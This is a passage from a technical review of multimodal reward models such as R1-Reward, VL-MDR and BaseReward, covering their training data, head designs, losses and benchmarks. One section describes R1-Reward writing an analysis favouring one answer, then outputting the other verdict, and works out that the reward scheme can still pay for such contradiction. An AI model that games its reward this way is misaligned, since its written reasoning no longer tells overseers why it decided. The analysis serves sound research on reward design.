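The second stage is the most open to question. A small gap between two scores may mean that the pair is poor, or that the difference is subtle and the surrogate hasn't learned to detect it. Replacing the chosen answer makes such a pair clearer and probably easier, so the reward model trains on fewer close cases. Because GPT-4o replaces only chosen answers, its style also becomes a clue to which answer is better. Wang and colleagues don't compare reward models trained with and without the rewritten answers, so it's unclear whether this stage helped.

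### Removing style clues and relabelling open data

The most direct attempt to remove style clues is *DT2IT-MRM* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose first author is at the University of Science and Technology of China. They argue that MM-RLHF has a style problem even though people labelled it, because the same few models answered its questions and the labellers usually preferred the stronger models' answers. A reward model can therefore do well by recognising a strong model's writing.

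Their method, DT2IT-MRM, begins with questions that have reference answers. For each question, the team picks one VLM at random from a pool of six and samples several answers from it, so that they share a style. GPT-5.2 then sees the reference and all the answers together, and scores each from 0 to 10 on accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics. It also decides how much each criterion should count for that question. The overall score is the weighted average

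$$S_i = \sum_{m=1}^{6} w_i^m s_i^m,$$

where $s_i^m$ is the score of answer *i* on criterion *m* and $w_i^m$ is the weight.

If every answer scores badly, a randomly chosen proprietary model writes a better one using the reference. If every answer scores well, the original VLM answers again from a noisy version of the image, which should produce a worse answer in the same style.

Judges that see several answers together can favour one because of its position in the list. GPT-5.2 therefore scores each answer again separately, and the team keeps a pair only if the same answer wins both rounds. For example, if two answers score 7.9 and 7.4 together but 7.5 and 7.6 separately, the team drops the pair because the order has reversed.

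This produced 337,000 pairs. The team added 133,000 more from datasets in which people had compared two images generated from the same text prompt. It turned each comparison into a question about both images, with statements such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2" as the chosen and rejected answers.

The team next cleaned five open datasets: RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID, WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF. Several existing reward models first voted on each pair. The team flipped the labels on half of the pairs where the vote contradicted the recorded label, choosing those with the strongest disagreement. It then applied its own reward model and kept every pair on which that model agreed with the label. A group of VLMs voted twice on each remaining pair, once with the answers in each order, and the team discarded any ties. It retrained the reward model on the cleaned data and used the improved version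 in the next round. After two rounds, the training set had 929,000 pairs.

The team measured the effect of each step on 6,128 pairs pooled from the three reward benchmarks. Scoring answers together gave 76.1 per cent accuracy. Adding better or worse answers where needed raised this to 76.9, and the separate scoring round raised it to 78.7, even though it cut the dataset from 405,000 pairs to 337,000. The image comparisons brought accuracy to 79.4. Adding the five open datasets without cleaning them lowered it to 75.5, while adding the cleaned versions raised it to 80.5. Cleaning therefore made a five-point difference, of which 3.9 points came from avoiding the loss caused by the uncleaned data and only 1.1 from improving on the earlier result.

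The team also trained reward models on equal amounts of its own single-image data and of four existing datasets. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Pairs | Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | MM-RLHF | 51.2 | 75.7 | 94.7 |
| 50,000 | DT2IT-MRM | 75.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| 83,000 | RLAIF-V | 77.9 | 71.9 | 72.4 |
| 83,000 | DT2IT-MRM | 76.3 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
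| 317,000 | VLFeedback | 63.4 | 74.9 | 81.8 |
| 317,000 | DT2IT-MRM | 77.9 | 79.1 | 80.6 |
| 337,000 | MMPR v1.2 | 70.9 | 64.4 | 73.5 |
| 337,000 | DT2IT-MRM | 77.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 |

The reward model trained on MM-RLHF does extremely well on the benchmark drawn from the same pool but barely beats chance on VL-RewardBench. This fits the team's complaint about style, because recognising answers from strong models would help on the first benchmark but not necessarily on the second. The datasets also differ in their questions and labellers, so the result isn't proof. The DT2IT-MRM rows show that going from 50,000 pairs to 337,000 adds less than two points on VL-RewardBench, which matters to anyone with a limited budget.

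### Whose judgement the labels record

Cleaning can also overwrite human preferences. The reward model trained on the uncleaned open data scored 92.9 per cent on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, where the annotators' rankings are the answer key, while the final model scored 89.4 per cent. The difference is only about six pairs and could be chance, but one would expect a drop if the cleaning had flipped some MM-RLHF labels because other models ranked those pairs differently. Some of those labels were presumably mistakes, but others may have been legitimate preferences.

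OpenAI's models have the most influence over this data, so a reward model from a Chinese laboratory may have learned many of its preferences from an American company's models. GPT-4o labelled one of Skywork's data sources, filtered the pool and rewrote chosen answers. GPT-5.2 scored all the single-image pairs that DT2IT-MRM began with. IXC-2.5-Reward also learned from labels by GPT-4o and GPT-4V. Even in MM-RLHF, GPT-4o expanded the annotators' short reasons into the longer critiques that the reward model learns to write, though it was instructed not to add anything speculative.

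A labeller's background hardly matters for many visual questions, such as whether there is a knife on the table. It matters more when two answers are both accurate but differ in tone, level of detail, or how readily they discuss a sensitive subject. In those cases, the weights GPT-5.2 sets for each question determine how much ethics counts against helpfulness. In MM-RLHF, annotators make that trade-off when they rank the answers, while ByteDance's annotators follow company guidelines that the team revises as its standards change.

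A model's safety score can depend heavily on how a benchmark defines safety. In the DT2IT-MRM paper, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 gets 99.8 per cent on the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench but 59.4 per cent on that of MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The public version of Multimodal RewardBench's safety part covers only social bias, whereas MM-RLHF's safety data is much more varied. The samples the MM-RLHF team built include 200 on jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), 200 on privacy and discrimination, 200 on violence, 150 on hacking and 100 on self-injury. Another 500 use images altered to make a VLM describe something that isn't there, which is more a test of perception than of ethics.

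When Zhang and colleagues gave their reward model the annotators' written reasons, it ranked all the image-question pairs in the MM-RLHF benchmark correctly but only 69 per cent of the safety pairs. The benchmark has few safety pairs, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Two other projects aim to make multimodal models safer. SPA-VL (2025) is a preference dataset for VLMs that covers many kinds of harm. DT2IT-MRM takes its safety prompts from SPA-VL but generates new answers and has GPT-5.2 score them, so it doesn't inherit SPA-VL's preferences. Safe RLHF-V (2025) uses reinforcement learning from human feedback.

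Zang and colleagues acknowledge that IXC-2.5-Reward's mainly English data is a limitation. The MM-RLHF team tested three VLMs on Chinese-language benchmarks before and after training them on its preference data. On the Chinese part of MMBench, a general test, one small model gained 13 points and the other two gained less than one. On the Chinese part of MME-RealWorld, which uses high-resolution images, all three lost between 0.6 and 1.0 points.

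Those results concern the trained VLMs, not the reward model. MM-RLHF, Skywork-VL Reward and DT2IT-MRM break down their reward models' accuracy by task and not by language, and none reports how well its reward model ranks answers to Chinese prompts. ByteDance uses Seed1.5-VL in its Doubao chatbot, so the model's preference data probably includes many Chinese prompts, but ByteDance's description of that data doesn't give the share.

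## Reward models that output a single score

A scalar reward model turns an image, a question and an answer into one number in a single pass through the network. The download page for IXC-2.5-Reward, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM model family, includes an example in which a user wants to buy the car in a photograph and asks about its advantages and weaknesses. One answer identifies the car as a Mercedes-Benz G-Class and discusses its off-road ability and fuel consumption, while the other identifies it as a Ferrari F8 Tributo and discusses its acceleration and running costs. Both read like competent car reviews, but the Mercedes answer scores 5.76 and the Ferrari answer scores −2.84. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap of 8.6 gives the Mercedes answer a probability of about 0.9998 of being preferred.

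### From the photograph to the number

IXC-2.5-Reward divides a high-resolution photograph into parts, which helps preserve small details. The vision encoder and projector turn these parts into visual tokens, and the language model processes these tokens, the question and the answer as one sequence. For each token, the language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

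The reward head turns the final layer's hidden states into the score. The simplest head is one linear layer:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. Skywork-VL Reward has such a head, which adds about 3,600 parameters to a model with seven billion.

In these language models, a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The states for the photograph and the question are therefore identical for both car answers. The states differ only from the first token where the answers diverge, and by the time the network processes the word "Ferrari", it can detect a mismatch with the visual tokens.

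### The last token or the average

Wang and colleagues at Skywork AI compute the score from the last-token state, which can draw on the whole sequence but must still carry evidence of any early mistake. If a long description of a kitchen table mentions a nonexistent bread knife in its second sentence, that evidence has to last through hundreds of tokens about other objects. The wording of the ending could also influence the score too much.

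Zang and colleagues average the states of all the tokens, so the state at the word "knife" contributes directly to the score. But the answer may make up only a small part of that average. If the image and question take up 1,000 tokens and the answer takes up 20, about 98 per cent of the average comes from states that the answer cannot affect. Two answers to the same question then produce almost the same average, and the head has to separate them. Training can compensate by exaggerating the differences, but a longer answer still has a larger share of the average, which could make the score depend on length.

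Neither team tested the other's choice. Their models also differ in backbone (the VLM a reward model is built on) and in training data, so their benchmark scores can't show which method is better.

### What the frozen parts cost

The vision encoder is frozen in both models, so training can't teach it to pick up details it misses. If two photographs of the kitchen table differ only in a small knife behind the bowl, and the encoder produces nearly the same features for both, the rest of the network receives nearly the same input. An answer that mentions the knife then gets nearly the same score for either photograph. More preference pairs would teach the model how often knives appear on kitchen tables, but wouldn't help it tell which photograph contains one.

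Training the encoder on a few hundred thousand preference labels could damage features it learned from a far larger set of images, because each label applies to a whole answer and gives little indication of which part of the image mattered.

Zang and colleagues froze the projector too, which preserved the existing match between visual and text tokens, so they needed no further data to restore it. Wang and colleagues trained the projector along with the language model and the head. Training it could help when the encoder has captured a detail, such as the difference between a 3 and an 8 on a chart axis, but the projector loses it while condensing the features. It could also degrade visual tokens that were already good. Again, neither team compared the two options.

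Skywork-VL Reward was trained in two stages, each with two passes through its data. The first stage used only multimodal pairs, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The second added text-only pairs and cut the learning rate to $10^{-6}$, so each update changed the model less. The finished model scored 90.1 per cent on RewardBench, a text-only test, compared with 82.1 for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B acting as judge. Training on text pairs could also weaken the model's reliance on the image, since the model can judge those pairs by wording alone. Wang and colleagues don't report scores from the end of the first stage, so the second stage's effect on visual judgement is unknown.

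### How large the head should be

Zhang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of these designs while developing BaseReward. They attached seven heads to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained them on the same data, about 200,000 pairs by default. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Layers in the head | Activation function | VL-RewardBench, overall | MM-RLHF-RewardBench, ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
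| 1 | none | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| 2 | none | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

The best head has two layers with a SiLU activation function between them:

$$r = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. With SiLU, the effect of one entry in the hidden state can depend on another, whereas with a linear head each entry always has the same effect on the score. For example, a confident description could raise the score when the image supports it and lower the score when it doesn't.

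Without an activation function, two linear layers are equivalent to one. The first two heads in the table can therefore represent the same scores, and any differences between them must come from the training process or chance. On VL-RewardBench the two heads differ by half a point, so SiLU's gain of 5.3 points is probably real. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench they differ by 2.9 points, or five pairs out of 170, which is as large as SiLU's gain over the two-layer head with no activation.

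Almost all of the improvement on VL-RewardBench came from hallucination pairs, where accuracy rose from 67.4 to 79.7 per cent. Accuracy on general questions stayed at 79.1 per cent. The overall gain may be larger than reported, because weighting the one-layer head's category scores by the number of pairs in each category gives about 68.4 instead of the reported 71.2. The same calculation for the SiLU head comes within 0.1 points of its reported score.

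Accuracy falls with three and four layers, then rises again with five. There is no obvious reason for this pattern, and Zhang and colleagues report only one result per head. Their results support using a small nonlinear head rather than a linear one, but they don't show that two layers are always best.

### Centring scores and dividing by length

The pairwise loss ignores the overall level of the scores, so Zhang and colleagues tried adding a penalty that centres each pair on zero:

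$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centre}} = \lambda\,(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2$$

Scores of 0.4 and −0.4 receive no penalty, while scores of 101.2 and 100.4 receive a very large one, even though both pairs differ by 0.8. Accuracy generally fell as the team raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1.

That result applies to ranking two answers to the same question, which is all these benchmarks measure. Centring might still help developers filter a dataset, which requires comparing scores across questions, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

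They also tried to reduce the bias towards long answers by dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length:

$$r' = \frac{r}{\log(l + 1)}$$

This didn't improve accuracy either. The formula also penalises length only when scores are positive, even though the pairwise loss on its own gives zero no special meaning. If a 20-token answer and a 200-token answer both score 2, their adjusted scores are 0.66 and 0.38, so the shorter one wins. If both score −2, the adjusted scores are −0.66 and −0.38, so the longer one wins.

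### Backbone, size and averaging

The choice of backbone affected scores more than either adjustment did. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 80.2 per cent on multimodal tests and 63.0 per cent on text-only tests, while one built on the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL3-8B averaged 72.1 and 76.8 per cent.

The multimodal average is misleading, though, because two of its four scores (ACC and ACC+) come from the 170 pairs of MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Qwen led by 9.8 and 18.2 points on those two measures and by 5.0 on VL-RewardBench, but InternVL led by 0.6 on the much larger Multimodal RewardBench. Qwen is a reasonable default, but its advantage isn't consistent across visual tasks.

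The same average understates the benefit of a larger model. Going from 7B to 32B parameters raised the average by only 0.9 points, to 81.1. But accuracy rose by 3.0 points on VL-RewardBench and 3.4 on Multimodal RewardBench, while both measures on the 170-pair test fell slightly. The text-only average rose by 6.1 points. These gains are modest for a model more than four times as large, and the extra computation matters especially in reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score every sampled answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend models under 10B when computing power is limited. They didn't test any models with 72B parameters or more.

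Adding pairs from three multimodal datasets to those from four text datasets did not improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results on two text benchmarks. Language models without vision did better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B when trained on the same text pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using separate reward models for text and multimodal questions, as Xiaomi does for MiMo-VL.

Combining reward models gave a small improvement on most tests. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on the seven datasets and averaged their scores for each answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its multimodal mean counts each of the three benchmarks once, so it isn't comparable with the averages above.

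| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal mean | Text mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9 | 90.6 | 72.6 | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.9 | 87.8 | 66.7 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Average of both | 83.4 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 80.7 |

The two models tied on VL-RewardBench but must have made different mistakes, because their average did 3.5 points better. On Multimodal RewardBench, the average did worse than Qwen alone. Adding a text-only Qwen3 8B model raised the text mean to 82.7 and left the multimodal mean unchanged.

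Averaging gives more influence to a model with larger score gaps. If one model scores answer A 0.5 higher than B and the other scores B 2 higher than A, B's average score is 0.75 higher. Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting each model by its average gap on 1,000 validation pairs, which gave a multimodal mean of 80.4. This was worse than a plain average, perhaps because it gave even more influence to a model whose gaps were already large. Weighting by validation accuracy gave 81.2.

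### The final BaseReward recipe

BaseReward uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two-layer SiLU head and the plain pairwise loss. Zhang and colleagues tried four learning rates and chose $3 \times 10^{-6}$. They trained with 128 pairs per batch on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

BaseReward's training data contains 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets. Three are multimodal: MMPR (2 million pairs), R1-Reward's data (200,000) and RLAIF-V (83,000). The other four are text-only: Olmo-2 (378,000), Tulu-3 (65,000), Ultra-Hard (63,000) and a mixed collection (63,000). Text makes up about a fifth of the pairs. The team included it partly because text-only pairs about safety and mathematics had also improved multimodal judgements. MMPR makes up about 70 per cent of the total, so any weaknesses in its automatic labels could have a large effect on the model.

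The finished BaseReward model scored 82.2 per cent on VL-RewardBench, 91.8 on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and 72.8 on Multimodal RewardBench. R1-Reward, which writes out its reasoning first, scored 82.2 on the last test. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of coding pairs in BaseReward's data. They also trained a second model on the older Qwen2-VL-7B. Combining the two models raised the scores to 84.4, 92.9 and 73.6 but roughly doubled the computation needed for scoring.

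These results are probably a little optimistic because the team chose the head and the datasets by their performance on some of the benchmarks it used to evaluate the finished model. It also tested most choices separately, so the best head for 200,000 pairs might not be the best for 2.8 million.

### Scoring several dimensions at once

A single score doesn't show why an answer was rated low. In a geometry example from Wang and colleagues, two answers calculate that a sector with a 10-degree angle and a 3-inch radius has an area of $\pi/4$. Skywork-VL Reward gives the first answer 5.86 and the second −15.5. The team says the second answer repeats "wait" too often, although the first also uses it several times. A developer who saw only the −15.5 might assume that the VLM had misread the diagram.

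VL-MDR, the reward model introduced in *Learning What Matters*, addresses this by scoring an answer on several dimensions and combining the results. The team, from Zhejiang University, Soochow Securities and two other universities, defined 21 dimensions, including object location, object counting, geometry, emotion and privacy. VL-MDR builds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the vision encoder and projector frozen.

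VL-MDR uses the hidden state at the end of the question to choose three relevant dimensions and give each a weight. It then uses the hidden state at the end of the answer to compute a score for every dimension. The final reward includes only the three chosen ones:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_{k \in T(x)} \alpha_k(x)\,\sigma(s_k)$$

$T(x)$ is the set of three dimensions chosen for the image and question *x*, $\alpha_k$ is the weight of dimension *k*, and $s_k$ is the answer's score on that dimension. The three weights add up to 1.

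For the question "What is on the table?", VL-MDR might select object location, object attributes and the overall scene, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the correct answer gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 on these dimensions after the sigmoid function, its reward is 0.87. If the knife answer gets 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, its reward is 0.50, and the low first score shows that the problem is the object's location.

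To train the model to produce these scores, the team collected 414,200 existing preference pairs and used three large VLMs to choose the relevant dimensions and compare the answers on each. It kept the 321,300 pairs on which the three VLMs' judgments matched each other and the original label. This probably removed many mislabelled pairs, but also some difficult ones.

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, VL-MDR's loss stops widening the gap between two answers' scores once it reaches 0.3, and it can learn from ties by pulling the two scores together. VL-MDR applies this loss to both the individual dimensions and the final reward, and uses a separate loss for choosing the right dimensions.

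The team trained several versions on the same 200,000 pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench to see which parts mattered. A single-score version reached 64.6 per cent overall, and the full design reached 70.8. A version with 21 outputs but no training on the individual dimensions reached 68.7, so about two-thirds of the gain came without dimension labels. Using all 21 dimensions instead of selecting three gave 69.8, one point below the full design, which could be chance on a test of 1,250 pairs.

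The extra outputs hardly slow the model down. On one Nvidia H20 GPU, VL-MDR took 0.218 GPU-hours to complete VL-RewardBench, or about 0.3 seconds per answer. Skywork-VL Reward took 0.216, IXC-2.5-Reward took 0.273, and three generative reward models took between 0.399 and 0.518. VL-MDR adds 17.9 million parameters, about 0.25 per cent of the backbone, and doesn't generate text.

After training on all its data, VL-MDR scored 73.1 per cent overall on VL-RewardBench, compared with 73.0 for Skywork-VL Reward. VL-MDR's macro accuracy was 71.8 per cent, three points higher than Skywork-VL Reward's. The team also used several reward models to choose DPO pairs for the same VLM. The VLMs trained on pairs chosen with VL-MDR and Skywork-VL Reward scored within 0.3 points of each other on all four tests. VL-MDR's explanations are therefore a stronger reason to use it than its training results.

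Those explanations can miss problems in an answer because VL-MDR chooses the dimensions before it takes the answer into account. If an answer to a harmless question about a street scene reveals someone's home address, the privacy score won't count unless VL-MDR had already chosen privacy as one of the three dimensions based on the question. The dimension labels also may not be very independent of each other. In 64.3 per cent of the original pairs, the preferences on all three dimensions matched the overall preference. Better answers may tend to be better in every respect, or the judges' overall impression may have influenced their ratings on each dimension.

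## Reward models that write a judgement first

VL-MDR's dimensions can trace a low score to an area such as object location, but a generative reward model can state the specific error, for example that the photograph shows no bread knife. Writing first might also make the verdict more accurate, because the model can count objects or redo a calculation before giving it. Chinese developers have tried several versions, which differ in how much the model writes and whether it judges one answer or compares two.

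### A critique, then a score

MM-RLHF-Reward-7B keeps the VLM's language head and adds a scoring head. It judges one answer at a time. The language head first writes a critique, which might point out that the answer mentions a knife that isn't in the photograph. The scoring head then computes a score from the image, question, answer and critique.

Zhang and colleagues trained both heads together by adding two losses:

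$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, y) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, c_w) - r(x, y_l, c_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image and question, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected answers, and $c$ is a critique. The first term trains the model to reproduce the annotators' reasons, as expanded by GPT-4o. The second is the usual pairwise loss. During training the scoring head receives only these reference critiques, but in use it receives the model's own, which are less accurate.

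With a scoring head alone, the strict score (ACC+) on MM-RLHF-RewardBench was about 50 per cent. Training on the annotators' brief reasons raised it by 5 points, and training on expanded versions raised it by 17. When the team supplied the annotators' own reasons at test time, both ACC and ACC+ reached about 90 per cent. A reason written to justify a ranking often reveals the ranking, so this result mainly shows that the scoring head can use a critique, though the team takes it as proof that good critiques are pivotal. The reported ACC+ values are also consistent with a test set of only 46 samples, on which a 5-point gain is about two samples.

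### A verdict of one token

ByteDance's judge for Seed1.5-VL receives the image, the question and two answers, and outputs "1" or "2" without explanation. It still counts as generative because the verdict comes from the language head. The probability of each token also measures the judge's confidence, which ByteDance uses as a reward when training Seed1.5-VL.

Seeing both answers makes the task easier in one respect, because the difference between them shows what to check. If the answers differ only in the bread knife, the judge can focus on that detail, whereas a scalar model scores each answer separately and has to pick out the knife without a comparison.

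The order of the answers can sway such a judge, so ByteDance runs each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer about the table a probability of 0.9 when that answer comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 0.75, a fairer estimate than either.

### Reasoning before the verdict

R1-Reward also compares two answers, but it writes a long analysis before choosing "1" or "2" and is not allowed to declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues built it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with about 200,000 preference pairs. Roughly half came from MM-RLHF, and the rest came from RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and WildVision-Battle.

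GPT-4o first wrote an analysis of each pair, with up to three attempts to reach the recorded label, and R1-Reward learned to imitate these analyses. The team then applied reinforcement learning only to pairs on which GPT-4o needed at least two attempts or failed all three. These pairs are harder, but they probably also include a higher proportion of wrong labels, since GPT-4o would tend to disagree with a wrong label.

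In the reinforcement learning stage, R1-Reward is the policy being trained. It writes an analysis and a verdict, and a simple rule checks the verdict against the label. The team first used Reinforce++, a modified form of PPO, but training collapsed at around step 150. The loss stopped being a valid number, and the model produced garbled text up to the maximum length.

### Why training collapsed, and the fix

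In PPO-style algorithms, an output's advantage is how much more or less reward it earned than expected. The loss also depends on how much the probability of each token has changed since the model wrote the output:

$$\rho = \exp(\log \pi_{\text{new}} - \log \pi_{\text{old}})$$

The loss for a token with advantage $A$ is

$$-\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clipping works when $A$ is positive, but when $A$ is negative and $\rho$ is large, the minimum is the unclipped term, so nothing limits the loss. In the team's example, a token's log probability rises from −10 to −0.1, which makes $\rho$ about 20,000. With an advantage of −1, the loss is also about 20,000, compared with about 1 for an ordinary token. Such jumps are more likely when developers drop the penalty on drift and reuse each batch for several updates, as many now do.

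StableReinforce, the team's modified algorithm, clips the difference in log probabilities before taking the exponential, which keeps $\rho$ between 0.001 and 1,000. This step, which the team calls Pre-CLIP, prevents numerical overflow. A token whose ratio would fall outside this range has no effect on the update, because the clipped value no longer depends on the model's weights.

The other problem came from applying GRPO's advantage normalisation across a whole batch. A verdict has only two possible values, and late in training most of a batch can be correct. If 255 judgements earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0, the mistake gets a normalised advantage of about −16, while each correct judgement gets about 0.06. StableReinforce sets any advantage beyond ±3 to zero.

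This filter has a drawback that the team doesn't discuss. With rewards of 0 and 1, a mistake's normalised advantage is $-\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the share of mistakes in the batch. When $p$ is below 10 per cent, this value is below −3, so the filter discards every mistake in the batch. Those mistakes may be the ones most worth learning from, although the training pairs are hard enough that accuracy might rarely exceed 90 per cent.

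On VL-RewardBench, R1-Reward reached 71.9 per cent overall, up from 64.8 after imitation alone. It reached 69.0 without the advantage filter and 67.4 without Pre-CLIP. The standard error on 1,250 pairs is about 1.3 points, so the filter's benefit is less certain than Pre-CLIP's.

### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and verdict

During training, R1-Reward sometimes argued that answer 2 was better and then output "1". If "1" happened to match the label, the reward reinforced the whole output, including the contradictory analysis. The team therefore had another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B check whether each verdict followed from its analysis, and combined three rewards:

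$$R = R_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Each component is 1 or 0. For an output in the right format, a correct verdict that agrees with the analysis earns 2, a correct verdict that contradicts it earns 1.5, and any wrong verdict earns 0.5. Multiplying the consistency reward by the result prevents a coherent but wrong judgement from earning it.

The model can still get a higher average reward by contradicting its own analysis. Suppose the analysis favours answer 1, but the model's hidden state implies a probability $q$ that answer 2 is correct. The average reward is $0.5 + q$ for outputting "2" and $0.5 + 1.5(1-q)$ for outputting "1", so contradicting the analysis gives the higher reward when $q$ exceeds 0.6. Zhang and colleagues report that removing the consistency reward made stable evaluation difficult, but they give no accuracy figure for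 that version.

Sampling 15 judgements and taking the majority verdict raised R1-Reward's overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench to 76.5 per cent, whereas sampling several critiques had brought MM-RLHF-Reward no significant gain. At least one of the 15 verdicts was correct for nearly every pair, which the team sees as a sign that R1-Reward could classify all of them. But with only two possible verdicts, 15 random guesses would include a correct one 99.997 per cent of the time.

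### Learning to reason with fewer multimodal labels

R1-Reward needed a GPT-4o analysis for every training pair. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents UnifiedReward-Think, which needed far fewer GPT-4o analyses and judges both answers about images and generated images. The team is from Fudan University, Tencent's Hunyuan group, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Innovation Institute.

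The model first learned the format from reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for a small set of comparisons between generated images. It then judged a much larger mixture of tasks, and the team fine-tuned it on the outputs that reached the correct verdict. In the final stage, they used GRPO to train it on the pairs it had got wrong, with one point for the right format and one for the right verdict. This method makes good use of both easy and hard pairs, but the middle stage can reinforce poor reasoning, because a guess between two answers passes the filter half the time.

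According to the comparison in *MSRL*, UnifiedReward-Think scores 72.2 per cent on VL-RewardBench (macro accuracy), only 1.4 points more than the earlier UnifiedReward. The difference is larger on Multimodal RewardBench, where UnifiedReward-Think scores 72.5 and UnifiedReward scores 62.1.

*MSRL*, by researchers at Northeastern University in Shenyang and ByteDance, starts from the observation that text preferences are plentiful and multimodal ones are scarce. Its method, also called MSRL, has three stages:

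1. The model learns the format from 40,000 text examples with written reasons, then goes through reinforcement learning on 400,000 text pairs. The vision encoder and projector stay frozen.
2. Reinforcement learning continues on about 20,000 multimodal pairs in which GPT-5 has replaced each image or video with a caption. The resulting model then writes several analyses of each captioned pair. The team keeps the most confident one that agrees with the majority verdict, and trains the model to write both the caption and this analysis from the image itself.
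3. The model goes through reinforcement learning on about 20,000 pairs with the real images and videos.

About 90 per cent of the reinforcement learning examples are therefore text only. In the last two stages, the model also earns 0.2 points for correctly naming the type of task before it judges.

With InternVL3.5-8B as the backbone, MSRL scored 75.9 per cent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6 for a generative model trained only on the multimodal pairs. Removing the text stage lowered the score to 68.8, and removing the final image stage lowered it to 72.6. The text stage matters most, but removing it also removes the examples that teach the format, so some of the seven-point loss may be unrelated to the preferences in the text pairs.

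It is less clear which skills carry over from text to images. The 8B model's accuracy rose by 18.2 points on general questions and 3.7 on hallucinations. A 4B model gained more on hallucinations (15.1 points) than on general questions (5.8).

The paper also puts the 8B model ahead of R1-Reward on Multimodal RewardBench, by 80.5 to 80.0, but this seems to be based on an error. The paper's table gives R1-Reward 58.8 for the general and reasoning subsets combined, while the scores in the R1-Reward paper average 78.6. Correcting that figure would raise R1-Reward's overall score to 84.9.

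### The designs on shared data

The BaseReward paper compares these designs most directly. Zhang and colleagues used the same roughly 200,000 pairs for all the trained models, and used GPT-4o to generate critiques and analyses for the designs that needed them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with macro accuracy in the VL-RewardBench column.

| Design | VL-RewardBench | Its hallucination pairs | Multimodal RewardBench | Its coding pairs | Its safety pairs |
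|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6 | 78.4 | 64.5 | 49.3 | 42.9 |
| Critique, then score | 62.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 78.5 |
| "1" or "2", without preference training | 53.1 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 77.6 |
| "1" or "2", trained | 73.1 | 77.2 | 69.3 | 55.5 | 75.3 |
| Long reasoning, imitation only | 64.1 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 57.4 | 95.7 |
| R1-Reward | 71.4 | 85.7 | 82.2 | 79.6 | 99.6 |

No design scores highest on both benchmarks. The scalar model scores 4.2 points higher than R1-Reward on VL-RewardBench but 17.7 points lower on Multimodal RewardBench. The critique model scores poorly on both, perhaps because its critiques came from GPT-4o rather than from people.

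The newer scalar model's result on VL-RewardBench is surprising because the scalar model in the R1-Reward paper, which had a two-layer head and used the same pairs and backbone, scored only 56.4 per cent overall. Weighting the newer model's category scores by the number of pairs gives an overall accuracy of about 76 per cent. That is about 20 points higher, a far larger gap than the one between R1-Reward and the newer scalar model. Tests of reward heads suggest that the choice of activation function could explain around five of those points, and the rest is unexplained. The R1-Reward paper's conclusion that reasoning beats a scalar score on the same data depended heavily on a weak baseline.

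*MSRL*, from a mostly separate team, compared scalar models with generative models that write no reasoning, training both on the same multimodal pairs. On VL-RewardBench, the scalar model scored 0.7 points higher at 4B parameters and 2.3 points lower at 8B, so changing only the output format seems to make little difference.

### Does missing data explain the gap?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that R1-Reward's lead in safety and coding comes from knowledge the VLM already had, and that a scalar model might catch up if its training included suitable pairs. Their experiments with individual datasets make this testable.

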